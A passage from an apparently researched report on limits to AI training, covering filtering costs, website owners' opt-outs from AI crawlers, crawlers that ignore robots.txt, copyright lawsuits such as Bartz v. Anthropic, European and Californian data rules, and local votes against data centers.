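A power shortage would do more damage to text that a model needs many attempts to get right. Suppose a developer wants a trillion tokens of correct solutions to hard problems, and its 100-billion-parameter model succeeds once in 50 attempts. Generating the solutions would take about 63 million H100 hours, or 18 percent of the training run's hours, for a small part of the training set. A developer saving power would probably drop the hardest problems first, which are the ones a strong model can still learn from.

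### What filtering costs

Filtering uses electricity too, but usually very little. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) breaks the cost of each token that a filter keeps into two parts:

(tokens scored ÷ tokens kept) × cost of scoring a token + cost of building the filter ÷ tokens kept.

A stricter filter takes more computation per token kept because it discards more of the text it scores. Scoring all 240 trillion tokens in Common Crawl's pages from before 2023 with a classifier of 100 million parameters would take 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.01 percent of the training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A model with 70 billion parameters would need 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 7 percent. Chips are about as efficient when reading text as in training, so scoring avoids the large loss of efficiency that comes with generating text.

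Developers rarely need to run the large model on more than a sample of the data. Yu and Xiong used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label 10,000 rewrites as faithful or unfaithful, then trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to reproduce those labels. The small model matched Flash-Lite's labels 95 percent of the time.

The same study reports the computing time needed to select text. Ranking documents by quality took 0.2 H100 hours for the 400-million-parameter model and 0.6 for the 1.1-billion one, compared with 2.7 and 19.2 hours for one pass of training. Repeatedly choosing the documents most useful to the model at that moment took 0.3 and 1.2 hours. Selection therefore added between 3 and 11 percent to the time for one pass, and the share was smaller for the larger model.

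A developer short of power has little reason to save power by filtering its training data less, since strict filtering cut the compute needed to reach a given score by about four-fifths in the Apple study. The gain is smaller for the largest runs, where looser filters work better, but a developer that has lost compute should, if anything, filter more strictly.

### When a power shortage would worsen the data

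Losing training compute lowers a developer's demand for text, while overtraining raises it. In the formula D ≈ √(20kC/6), the amount of text D depends only on the product of the overtraining factor k and the training compute C. A developer that loses three-quarters of its training compute and responds by overtraining fivefold needs √(5/4), or about 1.12, times as much text as before. If it overtrains less than fourfold, it needs less text than before.

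For a developer that already overtrains heavily, losing compute could even reduce the need to repeat training text. At GLM-5's ratio of 713 tokens per active parameter, a training run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would take about 770 trillion tokens, or nearly eight passes over the roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text on the web. With a quarter of the compute, it would take 385 trillion tokens, or just under four passes, and that much repetition does little harm.

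The conjecture is most plausible when power is short for serving users but not for training. A developer can protect its largest run by cutting the capacity it offers users, which gives it a strong reason to make the model smaller. C stays the same, k rises, and the run needs more text. If the developer has already used all the good text it can get, it has to repeat that text more often, add lower-quality pages or generate more text. Generating text with a small model takes little power, so data quality would fall mainly where rewriting existing text cannot replace new text, as with new facts and hard problems that need many attempts.

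None of these studies describes a developer that accepted worse text because it lacked electricity. The largest developers have mostly been able to get the power they wanted, so the argument that a shortage can lower data quality still rests on calculations.

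## How much text are its owners withholding?

The 300 trillion tokens of human text that training is forecast to use up by about 2028 include every page that search engines can read, even those whose owners do not want AI developers to use them. In 2024 and early 2025, owners refused this use for about 5 to 8 percent of the text in the large open training collections, and for 20 to 33 percent of the text from the biggest sites. Most of these refusals are only requests, so the amount of text a developer loses depends partly on whether it complies.

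For decades, site owners let search engines copy their pages because search results sent them visitors, but AI answers send far fewer. Conroy's *Making AI search smarter* cites a 2025 study in which people clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits where Google showed an AI summary, about half as often as when it showed none.

### Requests and barriers

Site owners usually refuse crawlers with a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a site that crawlers may read. Rules in the file can apply to named crawlers, so a newspaper can admit Google's search crawler and turn away GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI. But the file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. Neither can Content Signals, a newer line in the same file that can permit search and refuse AI training. Lee and Becker say in *Your site, your rules* that such entries express a preference and do not block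 anything.

| Method | What the owner does | Effect on a crawler |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt and similar files | Names unwelcome crawlers or uses | Only asks |
| Terms of service | Forbids crawling or AI training in writing | Only asks, though the owner may be able to sue |
| Login or paywall | Shows the text only to account holders | Stops crawlers without an account |
| Network block | Has a company such as Cloudflare refuse requests | Stops the crawlers it recognises |
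| Charge per crawl | Refuses the page until the crawler's operator pays | Stops the crawlers it recognises |
| Exclusive licence | Admits one developer and refuses the rest | Depends on how the owner refuses the rest |
| Private records | Keeps them offline and forbids suppliers to train on them | Out of a crawler's reach |

Network blocks have become the most important real barrier. Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20 percent of the web and can refuse a request before it reaches the site. From July to early December 2025, it blocked 416 billion requests from AI bots, according to Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare*. That count is a poor measure of how much text developers lost, since a crawler can request the same page many times.

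Ordinary defences against bots also stop crawlers, even where the owner has no policy on AI. In *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026), automated browsers visited 10,000 websites, and 7 to 15 percent of the visits were blocked, mostly by bot detection. Some AI bots can get past such defences by disguising themselves as human visitors.

The stock of 300 trillion tokens never included businesses' private records, so a company that forbids its software suppliers to train on its files does not make that stock run out sooner. But it does withhold data about particular jobs, which DePue considers the scarcest kind.

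### The first large measurement

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, measured how much training text these refusals cover. They examined 14,000 web domains from three open collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 4,000 were the largest domains by token count, and the other 10,000 were a random sample of domains that appear in all three. They checked monthly copies of each domain's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a domain's text as restricted if its robots.txt file completely barred at least one of the AI developers or web archives they tracked.

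| Text restricted by robots.txt | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All text in the three collections | about 1% | 5–7% |
| Text from the largest domains | under 3% | 20–33% |
| Text from news sites among the largest domains | 3% | nearly 45% |

The rise in restrictions began in mid-2023, right after OpenAI and Google introduced names that owners could use to refuse AI training. The figures overstate how much text any one developer would lose, because text counted as restricted if its owner blocked even one crawler. On the largest domains in C4, owners had blocked OpenAI from 25.9 percent of the text, Anthropic from 13.3 percent, Google's AI crawler from 9.8 percent and Meta from 4.1 percent.

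Terms of service restricted far more, 45 to 55 percent of all the text, but Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers ignore them. A site's terms also often contradict its robots.txt file.

Copies of the restricted text still exist. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, and anyone who downloaded it still has every page. Common Crawl obeys a site's robots.txt file when it visits, but a later refusal does not remove earlier copies. A developer that respects refusals only at the time of crawling therefore loses new pages, while one that applies today's refusals to its whole archive also loses the old ones.

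### Newer counts

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* that applying owners' refusals in force in January 2025 removed 8 percent of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. This is in line with Longpre and colleagues' forecast that the restricted share would rise by another 2 to 4 percentage points by April 2025.

Most later studies count websites instead of tokens. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6 percent of the top million sites and 25.2 percent of the top thousand fully blocked GPTBot in August and September 2025. Cloudflare reported in September 2026 that 17 percent of site owners restrict AI training, while fewer than 1 percent block search crawlers.

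The newest and largest count gives much lower figures. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) covers 3.4 million working sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, checked in October 2026. The share of sites that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.7 percent in Germany to 3.8 percent in the Czech Republic. Sites on a popularity list opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest.

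These results conflict less than they seem to. Lawenda's count covers ordinary small sites, most of which have no policy on AI. It also misses network blocks, which leave no trace in a site's files. The lists of sites came from Common Crawl, whose crawler cannot record sites that shut it out. In a random sample of registered Slovak domains, 4.3 percent of working sites opted out, compared with 2.9 percent on the Slovak list from Common Crawl. The counts weighted by tokens are the most useful for judging the supply of training text, but they are almost two years old.

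Lawenda also found that many owners never made the choice themselves. Sometime between early August and mid-September 2026, Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, made refusing AI training a default setting. This default produced 78 percent of all Czech opt-outs, and without it the Czech rate would have been 0.8 percent. Where refusal was on by default, 60 to 95 percent of a company's sites had it, compared with at most 2.1 percent where owners had to switch it on.

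The amount of withheld text could therefore change quickly if a few large companies change their defaults. Cloudflare has already changed its defaults twice. In July 2025 it began blocking AI training crawlers on newly added sites unless the owner chose otherwise, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. Since September 2026 it has recommended that new sites refuse AI training if they carry advertising and allow it otherwise.

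Cloudflare also softened its July 2026 plan to block crawlers that collect pages for both search and training, including Google's, wherever an owner had blocked training. In September it exempted Apple, Google and Microsoft, which had met its conditions or said when they would. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple honour requests not to train on a page, but Microsoft's Bing does not yet support such requests in robots.txt.

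Owners also have a reason not to block AI crawlers. According to PPC Land (2026), researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who used robots.txt to refuse them lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

### Crawlers that ignore the request

TollBit, which monitors bots and sells licences for publishers' content, reports that violations of robots.txt are common. Its *State of the AI Bots* found that 13.3 percent of AI bots' requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier share. Digiday reports that the share reached 30 percent by the last quarter. PPC Land reports about 15 percent in Europe for the first half of 2026, but this counts only page fetchers, which load a single page in response to a chatbot user's question.

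Page fetchers can follow different rules from training crawlers. OpenAI warns that robots.txt may not apply to its fetcher, since a person requested the page, but says site owners can keep text out of training by disallowing GPTBot. Anthropic promises that all three of its bots obey the file. TollBit counts every request for a forbidden page as a violation, whatever the operator has promised, so its totals don't show how often training crawlers break the rules.

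*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) followed 130 bots that identified themselves and found that they obeyed strict rules less often than lenient ones. Bots that hide their identity probably obey even less often. Companies that ignore these rules can therefore collect more text than those that comply, unless a network block stops them.

It is also unclear whether crawling for training is growing. TollBit measured a fall of about 15 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. On Cloudflare's network, crawling for training rose from 22 percent of crawler requests in spring 2025 to 52 percent in June 2026. Both may be right, because TollBit measures mainly publishers' sites while Cloudflare measures a much wider range, and because training's share of requests can rise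 while the number of training requests falls.

### How much sooner the text would run out

Suppose owners withhold a share w of the usable text, and training sets grow g-fold a year. Training then uses up the rest earlier by

ln(1/(1 − w)) ÷ ln(g) years.

The table uses the growth rate of 2.4 from Villalobos and colleagues' forecast and the slower rate of about 1.5 that recent disclosed training sets suggest.

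| Share withheld | Comparable measurement | Years earlier, growth of 2.4 | Years earlier, growth of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | robots.txt, all text, 2024 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 33% | robots.txt, largest domains, 2024 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 50% | Terms of service, all text, 2024 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 90% | None | 2.6 | 5.7 |

Restrictions at the level that Longpre and colleagues measured in robots.txt files would bring forward the date when developers run out of text by a month or two. Even if every developer obeyed every site's terms of service, that date would come less than two years sooner. A loss of 90 percent would leave an effective stock of 30 trillion tokens, less than the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If owners had withheld that much and developers had complied, the text would already have run out.

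The effect on a model would be just as small if all text were equally good. The 2022 scaling formula predicts that removing 8 percent of a 41-trillion-token training set would raise the model's loss by about 0.0015, and removing half would raise it by about 0.014.

### Is the withheld text the best text?

The assumption that withheld and available text are equal in quality is doubtful, because the owners who refuse are not typical. Longpre and colleagues found that most restrictions came from news sites, forums and social media. Fan and colleagues list the sites whose exclusion removes the most documents from FineWeb-Edu, and these sites mainly cover news, science and technology, and health.

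*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 that spread misinformation. In May 2025, 60 percent of the reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler in robots.txt, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. A developer that obeys robots.txt and doesn't otherwise filter the news it collects will therefore end up with a higher proportion of misinformation than the web contains.

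However, many of the newest refusals cover text of little value. The Shoptet setting covers thousands of online shops, and a model loses little without their product descriptions. When Fan and colleagues removed the refused pages, the overall mixture changed only slightly, with somewhat less news and science and somewhat more text from personal blogs.

### Training without the withheld text

Fan and colleagues tested how much a model gains from the refused pages. They trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from the full FineWeb-Edu dataset, and another on the same number of tokens from the dataset with the refused pages removed. For a third model, they also removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers, which took out another 4 percent of the tokens.

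| Training text | Average on ten general tests |
|---|---|
| Full collection | 42.5% |
| Without refused pages | 42.8% |
| Without refused pages or news sites | 42.6% |

The second model's small lead comes from one test, on which it scored 57.5 percent against 52.2. Across the other nine, it was 0.3 points behind. Differences this small are probably due to chance, so the experiment found no clear loss of general ability.

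Removing the news made so little difference partly because other sites repeat it. Fan and colleagues searched for 50-word passages from The New York Times. Removing the refused pages reduced the share of documents containing such a passage only from 0.35 to 0.27 percent, and many of the remaining matches were republished articles.

The model trained without the refused pages did do worse on more specialised knowledge. It was worse at recalling facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and at rejecting false statements written to mislead it. It also correctly answered slightly fewer questions about the contents of New York Times articles, 27.5 percent against 28.9 percent for the model trained with them.

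The clearest loss was in medicine. Fan and colleagues took a model that had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, excluding pages withheld by their owners, and trained it on another 100 billion with or without the withheld medical sites. Adding those sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0 percent, and on a test of facts about health and science from 44.5 to 46.9 percent. When a model trained on only 100 billion tokens in total, adding the sites did not improve the first score and raised the second by only 0.6 points. A model may need to learn the basics before specialist text helps. If so, withholding that text would hurt a leading model more than these small ones.

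The experiment also compared models trained on equal amounts of text. This comparison tests whether the pages that owners withheld are better than the others, but it cannot measure the harm to a developer that has no other text to replace them.

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) went much further and used only text in the public domain or under an open licence. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. These performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, which had trained on similar amounts of ordinary web text. The new models did well on tests of knowledge and programming but worse on tests of everyday common sense, probably because openly licensed collections contain few personal blogs and pages about hobbies.

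Open text is in short supply. The Common Pile has 8 terabytes, which at four bytes per token is about 2 trillion tokens, or a sixteenth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro used. A developer could match a good small model from 2023 without anyone's permission, but to train a leading model, it would have to repeat the collection many times or rely heavily on synthetic text.

### Who can pay for access

Developers can also pay owners for text they are not otherwise allowed to use. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. The parties seldom publish prices, but Google's 2024 agreement with the forum Reddit was reportedly worth about $60 million a year, and OpenAI's with the newspaper owner News Corp about $250 million over five years.

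The leading developers can afford such sums. Fifty agreements at $60 million a year each would cost $3 billion a year, about a sixth of the $19 billion projected for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Most agreements are probably much smaller. Universities and small companies cannot pay this much, and they depend on free collections, which lose text whenever an owner blocks Common Crawl. Some news sites block every well-known AI crawler except the one run by the company that has bought a licence.

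Separate negotiations also work only for large publishers. Cloudflare tried to solve this in 2025 with a charge for each page a crawler reads. At 1,750 tokens a page, 10 trillion tokens of usable text fill about 5.7 billion pages. If a developer's filter kept only a fifth of the pages, the developer would have to buy about 29 billion, which would cost about $290 million at one cent each. A large company could afford this, but it would discard most of the text it bought.

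Cloudflare is now moving from that model to payment each time an AI search service uses a page in an answer. Conroy calls this an experiment, and its first partners are small search companies. It might give publishers an income from AI search, but it doesn't cover training.

Google needs to buy less text than its competitors because few sites are willing to disappear from its search results. Search Engine Land reported in December 2025 that Google saw 3.2 times as many web pages as OpenAI and 4.8 times as many as Anthropic or Meta. Weiss and colleagues put its lead over other top AI companies at about twofold in 2026. Google does not necessarily train on every page it sees for search, and owners can refuse training separately. But Google still gets more text than anyone else from owners who do nothing, so owners' refusals may slow its rivals more.

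### What developers keep secret

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open collections such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu, because the leading developers do not publish their training data. A company that promises its crawler obeys robots.txt may still use old copies from Common Crawl, buy text from other firms that crawl the web, or keep pages whose owners later refused. Outsiders also do not usually know whether a licensed newspaper archive is used for training or only to supply links and quotations for a chatbot's answers.

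The secrecy makes it hard to put a price on text. A publisher can see in its server records how often a company's crawler visits, and Weiss and colleagues report that such records have helped publishers negotiate. The records don't show whether the company kept a page after filtering, or whether the page improved its model. The company could measure the effect of a publisher's text by training with and without it, as Fan and colleagues did, but it has little reason to tell the seller that the text is valuable.

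## How far does regulation tighten the limits on data and power?

Developers have to respect a text owner's refusal to allow training only if the law requires it, and a data center needs permits even where electricity is available. So far, data laws have mostly made some text more expensive or forced developers to disclose where their text came from, and have made little text unavailable. Local opposition has blocked or delayed many data center projects, and the votes of November 2026 will stop more. But American data center construction was still growing fast in mid-2026.

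### Is training on copyrighted text legal in the United States?

American copyright law gives authors the exclusive right to copy their work, and developers copy a text several times to prepare it for training. Developers' main defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the work. The AI cases depend mainly on whether training is "transformative", meaning that it uses the work for a new purpose, and whether it harms the authors' market.

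| Case | Material | Ruling on fair use | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Books | Training was fair use, keeping pirated books was not | Settled for $1.5 billion |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Books | Meta won because the authors lacked evidence | A claim about file sharing continues |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Summaries of legal points | Not fair use, but the tool was a search engine | Returning to the trial court |
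| New York Times v. OpenAI | News articles and books | None yet | Awaiting a decision without trial |

Bartz concerned more than seven million pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded, and millions of printed books that it later bought, often second-hand, and scanned after cutting off their bindings. In the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative". He held that scanning the bought books was also fair use, since Anthropic had only replaced its paper copies with digital ones, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not.

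Anthropic then agreed to settle the piracy claims for about $3,000 per book, covering more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). It must also destroy the pirated files, but it told the court that none of them were in the training data of any model it has released commercially. The authors gave up only claims about past copying and can still sue over future conduct or the models' output, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

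At 100,000 words per book, the books in the settlement contain about 60 billion tokens, or 0.15 percent of a 41-trillion-token training set. Anthropic is paying about $25 per thousand tokens for having pirated them. A trillion tokens at that rate would cost $25 billion, but under Alsup's ruling, a developer can legally buy a second-hand copy of a book for a few dollars and scan it.

Alsup also noted that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books, but would have had to spend more on writers, engineers and electricity for extra training. Limiting data can therefore increase demand for power, though Alsup did not estimate by how much.

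### The argument over harm to authors

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided Kadrey v. Meta in the same court. In the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), he agreed that training is transformative but thought it would be illegal in many circumstances, because models can flood the market with competing works. For example, a model trained on biographies can generate many new ones and reduce the sales of lesser-known books. Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison of training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, because one person with a model can produce countless competing works with very little effort. But the thirteen authors suing Meta had offered no evidence of such harm, so Meta won.

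Chhabria also dismissed as "ridiculous" the idea that rulings against developers would stop the technology. A developer that loses on fair use can usually continue if it pays for a licence. But licences can be hard to get, even for a rich company. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences for books, then found that publishers generally did not own the rights to license them for AI training. The authors owned those rights, and no organisation licensed them collectively. If the law required permission for every work, developers would probably leave out many books and web pages because finding the owner would cost more than the text is worth.

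The two judges also treated pirated copies differently. Alsup considered Anthropic's downloading separately from its training, while Chhabria judged Meta's downloading by its purpose, which was training. The remaining claim in Kadrey concerns uploading. Meta used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file often also upload parts of it to others, and the authors say this helped others copy their books. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) explains that a developer can have a good defence for training and still be liable for how it obtained or kept the text. The authors' appeal on training has to wait until the judge can send it up with other cases, according to Weld's *Authors Must Wait To Appeal Meta AI Order In 'Tidy Package'* (2026).

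### The first appeals court ruling

Thomson Reuters v. Ross is the first case about AI training to be decided by a federal appeals court. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each judgment. Ross built a competing search engine and trained it on about 25,000 memos that a contractor had prepared using thousands of these headnotes, according to National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* (2026). In September 2026 the Third Circuit held that this use of the headnotes was not fair use. Ross's tool served the same purpose as Westlaw, and Ross could have used the judgments themselves, which are free.

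The ruling may not apply to language models. In a footnote, the judges distinguished Ross's tool from generative AI because it could only find existing passages, not write new ones, according to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*.

Developers could have more trouble with another part of the ruling, in which the Third Circuit counted the lost chance to sell headnotes as training data among the harms to Thomson Reuters. Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to count lost licence fees, according to Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). Chhabria thought the argument circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the developer needed a licence, which is what the court has to decide. If other courts follow the Third Circuit, each licence a developer buys could help show that a market exists and that unlicensed training harms it.

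### What is at stake in the New York Times case

The case that could have the largest consequences is in Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling more than a dozen combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and in November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The publishers argue that OpenAI copied their work without a licence and used it to build products that compete with it. OpenAI and Microsoft reply that the models learn from the works and do not reproduce them.

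The US Justice Department supports OpenAI in a brief that describes training as "extraordinarily" transformative, though The Straits Times' *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case* notes that the brief is only advisory. The department warned that compulsory licensing could slow American AI, strengthen foreign competitors and leave the market to companies that can afford the fees, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation* (2026). The Russian news site The Insider reports that the department did not claim paid licensing would threaten the industry's existence. The government's position on this point is fairly close to Chhabria's, since both treat licensing mainly as a cost.

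Developers could still owe a great deal for past copying. Owners of registered works can ask for damages set by law, which normally run from $750 to $150,000 per work. A developer that lost a case over a million such works would owe at least $750 million and in theory up to $150 billion. This uncertainty gives developers a strong reason to settle, as Anthropic did.

Other cases may supply the evidence of harm that was missing in Kadrey. Music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics say Claude received nearly 120,000 requests for new lyrics in six months. Anthropic replies that the publishers cannot point to any lost sales (The Straits Times, *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence*). The judge did not rule at the October 2026 hearing. On 4 December another appeals court, the Second Circuit, revived two media companies' claims that OpenAI had taken their articles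 for training and removed the copyright information (Weld, 2026, *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*).

### Opt-outs in Europe

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a text to copy it for automated analysis, known as text and data mining, unless the owner has opted out. For text published online, the opt-out has to be machine-readable. A valid opt-out is legally binding in Europe, so a developer has to leave the text out of its training data or buy a licence.

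How much text this removes depends on what counts as machine-readable. Honouring robots.txt files removed only 8 percent of the tokens in Fan and colleagues' experiment. If ordinary terms of service also counted, the share could be about half, judging by Longpre and colleagues' figures. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court refused to accept such terms as machine-readable in a case about a photograph copied in 2021, because the photographer had not shown that software at the time could interpret them. Language models can interpret them now, so a case about recent copying might end differently.

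In November 2025 a Munich court held that the mining exception does not cover copies of text memorised in a model's parameters. It found that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models could reproduce song lyrics almost word for word. If higher courts agree, developers will need either licences or better ways to prevent memorisation.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training content. The official template asks large developers to list the top 10 percent of the websites they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken, but not the individual works. Publishing the summary doesn't remove any text from the training data, but it could help owners discover that a developer used their site and demand payment.

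### Privacy law

Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, covers even personal information that people have published themselves. A developer that scrapes web pages usually relies on "legitimate interests" as its legal basis. It must show that its purpose is lawful, that it needs the data for that purpose, and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. European regulators accepted in December 2024 that AI training can meet this test, depending on the circumstances, but warned that an authority could order a developer to delete an unlawfully trained model.

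This law has delayed or prevented training on data that developers wanted to use. In June 2024 Meta postponed training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts at the request of the Irish regulator. Meta began the training in May 2025, after giving users a form for objecting, and a Cologne court refused to stop it. In another Irish case, X agreed not to train its Grok models on posts it had collected from Europeans over about three months in 2024. Both cases involved little text compared with a leading training set, but posts like these are among the few large sources of recent everyday writing in Europe's smaller languages.

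### Britain and California

British law has an exception for text mining, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a European-style opt-out, which writers, musicians and film-makers strongly opposed. In March 2026 the government dropped its preference for that option, so commercial training in Britain on copyrighted text usually still needs a licence. A developer can avoid the rule by training elsewhere. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but had to abandon its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected the argument that the finished model was an infringing copy.

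Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish a short description of their training data. They must state its sources or owners, its approximate size, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether they bought or licensed any of it. The law only requires disclosure, but xAI sued to block it, arguing that the descriptions would reveal trade secrets. If a short description does reveal valuable information, developers may become more reluctant to buy unusual data that competitors could then copy.

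### Local votes against data centers

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centers. They favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that about 77 percent of all voters in these contests opposed the developments.

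Many of the measures fall well short of a ban. Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are on the ballot in 10 states tomorrow* (2026) lists 21 measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois. The Illinois measures and one in New Jersey were non-binding, and some towns in Maine voted only on temporary pauses. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts at least six places that banned data centers outright.

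The most common limit in the Midwest was a cap of 25 megawatts. This allows ordinary data centers but excludes any site that could train a leading model, since even Llama 3.1, from 2024, needed slightly more than that to train. In Sunbury, Ohio, the cap could end Amazon's plan for a $2 billion data center, according to CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026).

Local opposition was already affecting projects before these votes. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, found that it had blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion worth in the following three months, according to WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). In the second period, opponents blocked eight projects and delayed nine, so the totals include many projects that may still go ahead. The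 amount rose partly because companies were proposing more data centers.

State law often protects developers by letting them finish projects that already have approval, even if a town later changes its rules. Developers can also sue. In 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data center of more than a gigawatt, which OpenAI and Oracle were to use. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate land use. The township, which has only a few thousand residents, settled within weeks and allowed the project.

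A statewide ban would be harder to avoid than a local one. In April 2026 Maine's legislature voted to stop permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill. At least 21 Maine municipalities have adopted similar restrictions, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026). Maine has none of the largest AI sites, so the statewide pause would have had little effect on training, but the same rule in Texas or Ohio would matter far more.

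### Air permits and the cost of the grid

Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site, but gas turbines need an air permit. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a plant with large emissions must get its permit before construction starts and install effective pollution controls. The authorities have up to a year to decide once the application is complete.

At its first Memphis site, xAI ran turbines without such a permit and relied on an exemption for temporary equipment. Environmental groups argued that the exemption did not apply. In July 2025 the local health department granted a permit for 15 turbines, about a year after the first ones had arrived. By then xAI had been training models there for months, so the permit rules had not delayed its power supply. However, Capital B traces much of the national opposition to data centers back to the Memphis dispute.

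Rules on who pays for the grid raise developers' costs but may also make connections easier to get. In July 2025, Ohio's regulator ruled that new data centers above 25 megawatts served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests to connect to the utility's grid then fell from about 30 to 13 gigawatts. Developers with real projects now have fewer speculative competitors for connections, and other customers are less likely to pay for power lines that nobody uses.

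Texas passed a law in 2025 with a similar purpose. Customers who want 75 megawatts or more must help pay for the studies of their grid connection and disclose whether they have filed similar requests elsewhere in the state. New customers of this size must also let the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency, which is a minor burden for training.

Such rules may also affect how voters treat data centers. American utilities asked for or received more than $34 billion in rate increases in the first nine months of 2025, over twice as much as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025). Data centers are only one cause of these increases, which also pay for repairs to old grids and protection against storms and fires. But residents who believe they are paying for a technology company's power have a good reason to vote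 against its next project.

### Measures that speed construction

The federal government is trying to speed up construction. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to accelerate permits for data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand and make federal land available. The Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers and power plants. It has also ordered several old power plants to stay open past their planned closing dates. In December 2025 the federal energy regulator told the grid operator PJM to write clear rules for data centers that connect next to a power plant.

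These measures mostly affect federal permits and the grid. A town can still refuse to rezone private land, and a president's order does not override its decision. Building on federal land avoids that problem, but a data center there still needs turbines, transformers and power lines.

### Rules on the models themselves

Some laws regulate powerful models directly. California's SB 53 requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish their safety procedures, report on each new model when they release it, and inform the state of serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models above 10^25 FLOP to assess and reduce serious risks, and it allows the European Commission to restrict or withdraw a model. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 is above both thresholds. Such rules can delay a training run or a release even when the developer has enough text and electricity,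 so such a delay would not be evidence that either is scarce.

### Does regulation make the shortages worse?

The evidence mostly suggests that regulation makes training data more expensive and changes where developers get it. American courts have so far let developers train on books they obtained lawfully, and the largest penalty was for piracy. Anthropic had already switched to buying printed books before the ruling in its case. Licences can also give developers text they could not have scraped, such as a newspaper's subscriber-only archive. Regulation burdens universities and small companies more, because they cannot afford licences or lawsuits.

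A clear defeat for OpenAI in Manhattan could change this. Developers would then need permission to use much of the web, including millions of pages whose owners would be hard to find. They would probably pay large publishers, drop many small sites, and rely more on synthetic data and repeated training on the same text. Both take more computation, so a legal limit on text would increase demand for electricity, as Alsup's remark about Anthropic's alternatives to books suggests.

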